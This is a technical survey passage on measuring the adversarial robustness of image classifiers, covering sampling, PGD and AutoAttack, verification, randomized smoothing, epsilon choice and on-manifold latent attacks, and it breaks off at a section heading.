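An image's distance from the data manifold is hard to measure, so most robustness tests use its distance from a test input x, which is easy to calculate. They examine the ball of radius ε around x, which contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Testers can draw random points from this ball, use an attack to search it for errors, or try to prove that it contains none.

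### Random sampling

The simplest test adds random perturbations of the permitted size to the input and counts the wrong labels. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 perturbations and the label never changes. If a share p of the permitted perturbations caused errors, the chance that every draw missed them would be (1 − p)^10,000. At p = 0.0003 this chance is 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failing share is below about 0.0003.

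That says very little about the worst perturbation. Consider a CIFAR-10 classifier whose margin, the correct class's score minus its closest rival's, is a linear function of the 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker limited to an L-infinity change of 8/255 does best by moving every value by the full 8/255 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

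If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically moves by only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

Now suppose the margin is 0.1. A random sign pattern reverses the label only if its effect is almost six times the typical size, which happens about 4 times in a billion, so a test with 10,000 draws will almost certainly find no reversal. But an attacker who knows the weights can reverse the label with an eighth of the permitted change, because moving every value by one brightness step (1/255) in the right direction lowers the margin by 0.12.

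The worst effect is √D times the typical one, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet images with 150,528 values. So random sampling estimates the worst case less accurately as resolution rises.

### Estimating very rare failures

Measuring a probability of 4 in a billion by plain sampling takes many billions of draws. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduced the work with multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Let s(x) be the highest rival score minus the score of the original label, so that the classifier fails when s(x) ≥ 0. The method then runs as follows:

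1. Draw N random points from the ball, for example 10,000, and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that only the highest-scoring tenth of the points reach.
3. Discard the other points and copy the survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the ball or falls below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

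In the linear example, eight rounds with a share of 0.1 and a last round with a share of about 0.4 would give an estimate of 0.1^8 × 0.4, or about 4 in a billion. The final points are errors, so the tester can inspect them as examples. The rounds would never end if the ball contained no errors, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum, which in one experiment was e^(−250), or about 10^(−109).

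One test of multi-level splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification shows that this network can violate 172 of 500 properties. Multi-level splitting found at least one violation for each of the 172 and reported none for the other 328, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical run of multi-level splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. On a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, the two methods' estimates agreed where failures were common enough to compare.

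A failure probability is the right measure when inputs arise by chance. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) mentions the use of multi-level splitting to estimate how often autonomous driving policies fail, where the danger is an unlucky combination of traffic events. The measure can mislead when an attacker chooses the input. An attacker would succeed every time against the linear classifier, even though 4 in a billion would be an accurate estimate of its failure probability. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest error may matter more against an attacker than how common errors are, and that errors can occupy a region too small for their method to find.

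### Projected gradient descent

An attack uses information about the model to decide where in the ball to look. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises a loss L, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one step of the L-infinity version as

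δ_t = proj(δ_(t−1) + α · sign(∇L)),

where α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current image. The attack starts from a random δ within the limit. At each step it computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result back into the ball. If a value has already changed by 7/255 and the step adds 2/255, for instance, the projection cuts the total from 9/255 to 8/255. Implementations also keep each pixel between 0 and 1.

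For the linear classifier, each component of the gradient has the same sign at every input. With a step size of α = 2/255, every input value reaches its most damaging setting within eight steps, even from the opposite limit. Eight gradient computations are therefore enough to find the exact worst case, which random sampling would never find in practice.

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the search can end where no small step improves the attack, even though there is a more damaging perturbation elsewhere in the ball. More steps and several random starts reduce this risk. Bartoldson and colleagues use 10 steps to attack images during adversarial training and 40 steps for most of their measurements. They note that the 40-step attack tends to give robust accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, a stronger but much slower test.

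### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The result of a PGD test depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a tester who chooses them badly will report a robust accuracy that is too high. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two versions of Auto-PGD, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack.

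Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. One version raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between class scores by the spread of those scores. This helps when a network's scores are very large. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes neither the label nor the ratio, but it can push the predicted probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and plain PGD stops moving.

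The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack searches for the closest point to the input at which the model's prediction changes. Square Attack needs no gradient, since it changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates how stronger attacks tighten the bound. A robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 46 of 50 images correctly, and after a simple PGD attack it still labelled 29 correctly (58%). Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced this to 27, and Auto-PGD with the ratio loss fooled the model on one more image, leaving 26 (52%). Fifty images are too few to estimate the model's robust accuracy reliably, but the attacks used the same images, so the fall from 58% to 52% comes from better searching.

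Small changes in procedure can also affect results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and used a quarter of the test images. Its results were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, roughly the gap between third and fourth place on the leaderboard.

The leaderboard restricts which defences may enter so that its fixed test stays meaningful. Croce and colleagues generally require a defence to have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. Defences without these properties often just make the gradient harder to follow. The organisers also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. RobustBench lists the lowest reported accuracy under attack as the best known robust accuracy, and for some entries this is far below the result of the fixed test.

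| Defence (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse removes small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. The tailored attack replaces this operation with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. Against AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to improve the top-ranked network by about 1.5 percentage points. Against the tailored attack, the score fell slightly below that of the original network, so the apparent gain may have come entirely from a weakness in AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls the MeanSparse network the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the 75.28% score.

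The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, by the best known figures, is the original network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. It labels 93.68% of unperturbed test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of at most 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it in first place in June 2026.

### Proving that a ball contains no errors

The goal of formal verification is to prove that s(x + δ) < 0 for every permitted δ. For the linear classifier, the proof takes one line of arithmetic. No perturbation can lower the margin by more than 0.964, so every input with a larger margin is certainly robust.

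Deep networks are harder to verify. Many consist of linear steps joined by ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The network is linear as long as no unit switches state. If perturbations within the ball can switch n units, an exact verifier may have to examine up to 2^n linear pieces. Webb and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-hard, which makes an efficient method for all networks unlikely.

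Many verifiers therefore compute an outer bound, a simpler region that contains every output the ball can produce. If the label is right throughout this region, it is right throughout the ball; otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, suppose two hidden units always have equal values between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first minus the second. The true margin is always 0.5. But a bound that treats the units separately includes the case where the first is 0 and the second is 1, which gives a margin of −0.5, so it cannot confirm the label.

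A failed proof is thus as inconclusive as a failed attack. For one model on RobustBench, however, the lower bound from proofs nearly equals the upper bound from attacks. Its developers trained it to be easy to verify and proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, while AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%. The true figure is therefore known to within 40 of the 10,000 test images. But the model labels only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly, less than half the rate of the top-ranked network.

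Proving robustness can also require too much memory. Webb and colleagues tried a certification method on a small network for handwritten digits. The method worked at ε = 0.1 once the network had enough robust training, but it ran out of graphics processor memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

### Randomized smoothing

Random draws can support a guarantee if the classifier itself is built from them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input, and ask which label f gives most often. This majority label defines a new, smoothed classifier g:

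g(x) = arg max_c P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then g gives the same label at every point within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If p_B is simply set to 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

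This is because moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, the boundary of f is flat and at right angles to δ, and even then the majority changes only at distance R.

For example, with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. If f gives the same label for all 10,000 noisy copies, then p_A is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and R = 0.25 × 3.43 ≈ 0.86. These copies bound the worst case for the smoothed classifier because an attacker has to change the average over the cloud instead of finding one bad point. The same number of unanimous draws could not bound the worst case for an ordinary classifier. R grows slowly with more draws, and even a million copies with the same label would raise it only to 1.13.

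The guarantee covers g rather than f, and it has a small chance of being wrong, set by the confidence level. Obtaining it requires running the network thousands of times per image. The method also suits the L2 norm much better than L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, so a radius of 0.86 only covers changes of about 4/255 per value. More noise would extend the radius, but σ = 0.25 is already a quarter of the full brightness range, and f has to recognise the image with that noise added.

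Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly labelled throughout an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* raised this to 71% by first cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. Both figures are true lower bounds, but the radius is small. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet image moves each pixel value by a third of one brightness step.

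### How large epsilon should be

A useful ε is large enough to include changes an attacker might make and small enough that the true label stays the same. In practice, most researchers take ε from an existing benchmark. Bunzel compared 186 robust models at the four standard settings with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

| Data | Norm and ε | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy (points) |
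|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The losses are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related architecture's figure for about half of the models. They still show that models trained to resist perturbations of the chosen size, ε, usually make more mistakes on ordinary images.

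One way to check whether ε is too large is to measure how far apart the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.21 apart in the L-infinity norm. Balls of radius 0.1 around images from different classes would therefore not overlap, so some classifier could label every training image correctly throughout its ball. The usual radius is 8/255, or 0.031, which is less than a third of that. On this evidence, low robust accuracy at 8/255 is due to the networks and their training.

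Tests with people cast doubt on whether 8/255 is a safe distance. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had labelled wrongly, and asked GPT-4 to label them too. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. Others (39% of the invalid images) led most of the people to make the same mistake as the network, such as seeing another animal in an image labelled "horse".

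The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured distances only between collected images. Real classes also contain many images that nobody has collected, so two classes can be closer together than their collected images are. An adversarially perturbed image of a horse may therefore resemble a plausible picture of a deer even though no deer image in the training set is nearby.

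Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is rough because the raters were few and close to the project. They also probably couldn't have identified all of these tiny images even before the attack. But if a noticeable share of the perturbed images no longer fit their labels, perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is neither possible nor desirable.

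Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and extrapolating the trend. They predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited training, close to the 90.46% they estimate for people on the attacked images. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Extrapolating so far beyond the networks they trained is speculative, but the result suggests that larger models and more data alone will not close the gap.

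Instead of picking a single ε, testers can measure how far each input must be perturbed before the model fails. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, use the term adversarial severity for the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance for each input, because it may miss a closer adversarial example.

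Results at one ε may not carry over to another. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier while it trained to resist changes of up to 0.1. Failures at 0.2 also became rarer, but failures at 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 rounds of robust training. A curve of robust accuracy against ε would show this problem, which a single measurement at 0.1 would miss.

### What a fixed norm leaves out

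Many changes that don't affect the true label are large when measured pixel by pixel. Shifting a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe can turn every dark pixel light, and brightening a whole photograph by 5% of the full range exceeds a per-pixel limit of 8/255. A ball small enough to preserve labels doesn't include such changes, so high robust accuracy doesn't show that a model handles them correctly.

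Robustness to small L-infinity changes can coincide with worse performance on other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy simulated fog. The standard model, with a robust accuracy of 0%, labelled 74.4% of the images correctly, while three models trained to resist L-infinity changes scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which they note does help on average across the corruptions in the same collection. A user who expects fog should still test with fog. Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest measuring robustness to more natural changes by perturbing an image's latent code instead of its pixels.

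### Standards and legal duties

Published standards describe how to test robustness but don't specify how robust a model should be. The first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. The second part, from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties.

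Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and other attacks. The article doesn't specify a norm, ε or minimum robust accuracy, so a provider has to justify a threat model for the system's actual use.

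The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

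## Testing predictions along the data manifold

Testers can perturb an image's latent code to include realistic changes that are too large for a small pixel ball, such as a thicker stroke in a handwritten 8. If the generative model is good, every image produced this way looks like real data. But testers can no longer rely on a small pixel distance to keep the true label the same.

### A definition that includes the label

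Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore put the true label into the definition. Let p(y | x̃) be the probability that a real input identical to x̃ has the label y. An image x̃, made by perturbing an image x with label y, is an on-manifold adversarial example if

1. the classifier gives x̃ a label other than y;
2. y is still the most probable true label: p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

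They illustrate the second condition with inputs that are single numbers. Suppose every input of class A is exactly 0 and every input of class B is exactly 0.1. An attacker who may change the input by 0.1 can turn a 0 into 0.1, and any accurate classifier will then switch from A to B. The switch is correct because an input of 0.1 always belongs to B, but it would count as an error if we assumed that the label stays the same.

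Stutz and colleagues use the same reasoning against a 2018 proof by Tsipras and colleagues that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a particular artificial dataset. The attacker in that proof can move an input to a place where the other class is more probable. Under the definition above, an input moved there is not an adversarial example.

Nobody knows p(y | x̃) for photographs, so testers have to approximate the definition's second condition. The definition also doesn't apply to images off the manifold, because p(y | x̃) is undefined where no real inputs exist.

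### The steps of the test

An on-manifold test of an image x with label y has five steps:

1. Encode the image to get its latent code z.
2. Choose a perturbation ζ of the code, with ‖ζ‖ ≤ η.
3. Decode z + ζ to get a new image x̃.
4. Run the classifier on x̃.
5. If the classifier's label is not y, check that the true label of x̃ is still y.

Projected gradient descent can find ζ much as it finds a pixel perturbation, because the gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier and the decoder to the code. η limits only the change in the code, so the change in pixels can be large.

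For most of their experiments, Stutz and colleagues used VAE-GANs as generative models. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder trained so that its latent codes follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one. A VAE-GAN adds a second network trained to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones, which helps train the decoder to produce realistic images. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so the decoder for 5s was trained only on 5s. They rely on this for step 5. Their latent codes had ten entries. An attack could change each entry by up to 0.3 but had to keep it between −2 and 2, which excludes the rarest codes.

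Decoding the unperturbed code z does not return exactly x, so a tester should also run the classifier on that reconstruction. An error there comes from the generative model's inaccuracy, not from the attack.

### Ordinary attacks measured against a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they know exactly. It contains 28-by-28-pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, and a program turns these numbers into pixels, so no learned decoder is needed. They also used three real datasets with learned manifolds: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (celebrities' faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female).

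They first attacked the pixels in the ordinary way and measured how far the adversarial examples lay from the manifold. On FONTS, they searched for the six numbers that generate the image closest to each adversarial example. The search almost always led back to the original test image, so the distance from the manifold was about as long as the perturbation, which means the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by the flat subspace through a test image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and the result was similar.

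Like Shamir and colleagues' measurements, this does not show that attacks prefer off-manifold directions, because a random perturbation would also be mostly off-manifold. On average, less than 1% of its squared length would lie along the 6-dimensional FONTS manifold, and about 6% along the 50-dimensional subspace for EMNIST.

A detector cannot use this measurement directly because it receives only one image. Stutz and colleagues note that they needed both the adversarial example and the original.

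### Errors on the manifold and ordinary test errors

Attacks on the latent code also succeeded, though Stutz and colleagues found these adversarial examples much harder to obtain. The changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, were meaningful to a person. On CelebA, most of the resulting faces were not very realistic because the VAE-GANs could not model faces well.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and tested each one against both attacks. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to label new images correctly. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could occur in the data, so it is an ordinary test error that the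 attacker found by searching.

The link does not follow automatically from the definition of the success rate, which counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The link was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the learned manifold, whose images were not close enough to real errors.

If they are right, training on latent attacks should improve ordinary accuracy. It helped a lot on FONTS, especially with few training images, less on EMNIST, and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the VAE-GAN with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar changes restored the benefit there, which suggests that the generative model was the weak point.

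### Latent robustness metrics

Buzhinsky and colleagues turned the latent test into a set of eight metrics. Six of them describe a classifier as a whole:

| Measure | On newly generated images | On reconstructions of real images |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the correct label, without an attack | Latent generation accuracy | Latent reconstruction accuracy |
| Average latent distance to the nearest error | Latent adversarial generation severity | Latent adversarial reconstruction severity |
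| Share with no error within a chosen latent distance | Latent adversarial generation accuracy | Latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy |

The other two describe a single image. Local latent noise accuracy is the share of random latent changes that leave the label correct, and local latent adversarial robustness is the size of the smallest latent change that makes the label wrong.

A latent code can also move off the manifold. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, adding noise makes them longer on average, and the decoder then has to draw images from codes unlike those it was trained on. Buzhinsky and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the result. With a noise level ν and a random vector ξ of standard normal numbers, the new code is

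z′ = (z + νξ) / √(1 + ν²).

Each entry of z + νξ has a variance of 1 + ν², so dividing by √(1 + ν²) brings it back to 1. The attack starts from the original code shrunk by the same factor, to 0.89 times its size for ν = 0.5 and 0.71 times for ν = 1, and looks for the shortest change that makes the classifier wrong. Under this noise model, shorter changes are more probable, so limiting a change's length also limits how improbable it can be.

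The table gives results for five classifiers that sorted CelebA faces by gender. Both distances are L2 lengths divided by the square root of the number of entries. The latent distances are for reconstructed images with ν = 0.5.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Pixel distance to an error | Latent distance to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.080 |
| Several passes | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
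| With ordinary data augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.091 |
| With noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| With both | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.083 |

Training on noisy images more than tripled the pixel distance but left the latent distance about the same. The latent distances follow ordinary accuracy closely, with only the two least accurate classifiers out of order. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding, although Buzhinsky and colleagues used different generative models and compared different ways of training.

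On MNIST, by contrast, pixel and latent robustness rose together. The attacks needed such large changes that they ended in parts of the latent space that the generative models had not been trained on, so the MNIST figures are less informative about realistic digits.

The absolute distances are less reliable than the ranking of the five classifiers. At ν = 0.5, about half of the smallest successful changes on CelebA produced faces with visible flaws, even though the attacked codes were more probable than the original ones, so some of the measured errors probably reflect weaknesses of the decoder. But all five classifiers were tested with the same decoder, so their ranking may still be informative. The classifiers were also small, with about 300,000 parameters each, and the attack may have missed closer errors.

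### Two studies that seem to disagree

Researchers disagree about how vulnerable classifiers are on the manifold. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that latent attacks had little success. They trained a network to detect whether a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel image crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a latent code and determines the true label from the curve's coordinates, so they could recompute the label after every attack instead of assuming it had stayed the same.

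After training on 66 million curves, the network labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. Under the most damaging latent attack, accuracy fell only to 94.8%. A pixel attack that was hard to notice reduced it to 12.86%.

The remaining latent errors tended to be hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from the true boundary by moving its code until the recomputed label changed. About 6% of all curves lay within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the curves the network got wrong without an attack. Errors from latent attacks were closer to the boundary than typical curves but farther from it than errors made without an attack. Errors from pixel attacks occurred almost everywhere, including on curves with an obvious crossing.

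Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached a very different result with learned generative models in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They state that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The table shows the remaining accuracy under each attack.

| Data | Ordinary training, pixel attack | Ordinary training, latent attack | Adversarial training, pixel attack | Adversarial training, latent attack |
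|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

For ordinary networks, the claim holds only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pixel attack did more damage. The large gap is in the adversarially trained networks, which were trained against the pixel attack but not the latent one. Conversely, a CIFAR-10 network trained on latent attacks kept 26.66% accuracy against them but only 3.21% against pixel attacks.

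Even so, 3.41% accuracy is far from 94.8%. The size of the permitted change alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because Kindermans and Staats tried nine limits, the largest 256 times the smallest, and reported the result for the most damaging one. Beyond a certain size, larger attacks were less effective. They changed the true label more often, and the network then correctly predicted the new label. Some also produced curves that were easier to classify.

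The way the two studies assign labels probably matters more. Xiao and colleagues tell the generative model which class to draw and keep that class as the true label. If Kindermans and Staats had also kept the original labels, they would have counted a curve as a successful attack whenever its true label changed and the network correctly predicted the new label. This would have made larger limits appear more damaging. On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues allowed latent changes of up to 1, which is one standard deviation if the codes follow the usual distribution, so some of their digits may well have changed class.

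The quality of the generative model is another likely cause. The program that draws the curves produces only valid curves, but a learned decoder can produce flawed images, and an attack will find them if they fool the classifier. The classifiers also differed in accuracy, and latent attacks succeed more often on less accurate classifiers. Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.2% of ordinary test images, compared with 1.25% for the curve network. The curve network's accuracy fell to 89.35% when it was trained on only about 33,000 images.

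But the 94.8% figure may be too favourable. The attack pushed the network away from the original label without trying to keep the true label fixed. Whenever it crossed the true class boundary, it may have missed real errors on the original side. As with pixel attacks, the result is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change.

Xiao and colleagues also ran an experiment without the generative model or large changes. They limited the L2 length of pixel perturbations and confined them to either the 500 directions in which a CIFAR-10 class varies most or the 500 in which it varies least. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% under perturbations in the high-variance directions and 22% in the low-variance ones. Directions in which real images vary thus seem at least as dangerous as the others. But the 500 high-variance directions only roughly approximate the manifold,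 since a CIFAR-10 class has an estimated 10 to 20 dimensions. Xiao and colleagues contradict themselves about which attack did more damage to an adversarially trained network.

### When a 5 becomes a 6

A single digit illustrates the dispute over labels. Suppose a tester encodes a handwritten 5 and changes its code until the lower curve in the decoded image almost closes. The image now resembles a 6, and the classifier labels it "6". The test records an error because the tester used the decoder for 5s.

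Whether the classifier made an error depends on what people would see in the image:

- If they clearly see a 5, the classifier is wrong, and the image is an on-manifold adversarial example.
- If they clearly see a 6, the classifier is right and the label recorded by the test is wrong.
- If they see neither digit, the decoder has left the manifold. The classifier's answer may still be of interest, but it tells the tester nothing about errors on realistic digits.
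- If some see a 5 and others a 6, there may be no correct answer for the classifier to miss.

In the last case, even a perfect generative model would not be enough to determine the label. Suppose 5s and 6s are equally common and, out of every 10,000 of each, one 5 and four 6s look exactly like this image. A perfect decoder for 5s should then sometimes generate it. But the probability that the image is a 5 is only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so it fails the second condition of the definition.

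Separate decoders for each class therefore preserve the label only if the classes do not overlap. Kindermans and Staats object to this assumption in Stutz and colleagues' work because even in MNIST a 7 can be indistinguishable from a 1. The assumption also leaves the true boundary between the classes out of the latent space, so the tester cannot measure how close an image is to that boundary.

A tester could compute the image's probability under the model of 5s and under the model of 6s, and discard the image if the model of 6s gives the higher probability. But this comparison is itself a classifier and can make errors. If its label differs from that of the network under test, the tester still has to find out which is right.

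A program can determine the correct label for the curves. Unlike a real handwritten digit, a generated digit has no writer who knows which digit was intended, so its label can only mean what people would call it. The safest procedure is to show the image to several people without telling them the original class, and to count an error only if they agree on that class. Gender is harder to check for generated CelebA faces, because they belong to no real person and the label can only reflect how people perceive them.

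Wrong labels also matter when developers train on the generated images. Stutz and colleagues used one VAE-GAN for all classes, so nothing kept a code within its original class. They reduced the permitted change from 0.3 to 0.1, but some images still crossed into another class. Training on these images slightly reduced ordinary accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST, whereas training with a separate VAE-GAN for each class had improved it.

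### Generating realistic test cases

Software engineers face the same problem when they generate test inputs in bulk. They often judge a set of tests by its neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one input activates above some threshold. High coverage is meant to show that the tests exercised most of the network.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked the output of three published test generators. They trained a VAE on the same data as the network under test and rejected every input to which the VAE assigned too low a probability. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by this standard, and in the worst case all of them were.

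Invalid tests can make a test set look more thorough than it is. One generator's first 100 valid inputs activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small digit classifier. Adding its first 100 invalid inputs raised the total to 42, even though those inputs don't test how the classifier treats digits. To avoid this, Dola and colleagues changed the search to increase both the generator's original objective and the input's probability under the VAE.

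The 42% share depends on where they set the VAE's threshold. They chose the value that best separated the training data from a second dataset containing entirely different kinds of objects. A threshold chosen this way can reject noise or a picture of something else, but it may well accept a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6.

Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, generate new tests instead of filtering existing ones. They train a VAE whose decoder takes a class label and a latent code. To make a test, they choose a label and a random code, decode them, and keep the image if the classifier's answer differs from the label. They discard an image if its code is too close to that of an earlier test with the same label. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a similar search and adds that testers could record how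 well a model performs in each region of the latent space.

Random codes rarely expose errors in a good classifier, so Byun and colleagues also offer a directed search for codes that make the classifier uncertain. They measure uncertainty by how much its predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. The search also favours codes near the centre of the latent space, where they expect more realistic images. They report thousands of realistic images that the tested models got wrong, even when the models were well trained.

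But a search for uncertainty may favour images whose labels are in doubt. In Byun and colleagues' example latent space, 4s and 9s lie side by side, and they note that a code from this area may produce an image that looks like both. A good classifier should be uncertain about such an image. Rewarding codes near the centre does not solve this, since the centre of the latent space can be close to a boundary between classes. In a space with many dimensions, rewarding these codes can also make the tests less varied. A standard normal code with 64 entries typically has a length of about 8, so codes close to the centre are rare, and Buzhinsky and colleagues observed that shrinking a code moves the image towards an average member of its class.

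Some newer methods check realism in two ways. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes one that uses a generative model to keep an image's features plausible and a perceptual quality measure to keep its pixels plausible. Such tests can find more meaningful faults, but they cannot guarantee that none remain.

Diffusion models usually generate sharper images than VAEs, so using them as generators should produce fewer tests with visible flaws. Standard diffusion models, however, start from noise with as many values as the image. Searching over this noise is not confined to a few dimensions, as it is with a VAE's code, so the tester has to rely more on the limit η. A sharp image can also still have an ambiguous label, such as a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6.

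## Scores computed from a classifier's latent representations

The tests described so far start from an image with a known label, but a detector has to judge an image without one. Distance in pixels cannot separate attacks from harmless noise, so many detectors examine the image's latent representation instead.

Attacks and noise should differ more in a classifier's latent representations than in its inputs. A classifier usually computes its class scores as a linear function of the last hidden layer, so a perturbation can change the predicted label only if it moves that layer's activations across a decision boundary. Random noise of the same length rarely moves them that far. A successful attack moves the representation out of the original class's region, and a detector can flag the attack if the new representation is also unusual for the wrongly predicted class.

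### From an image to a score

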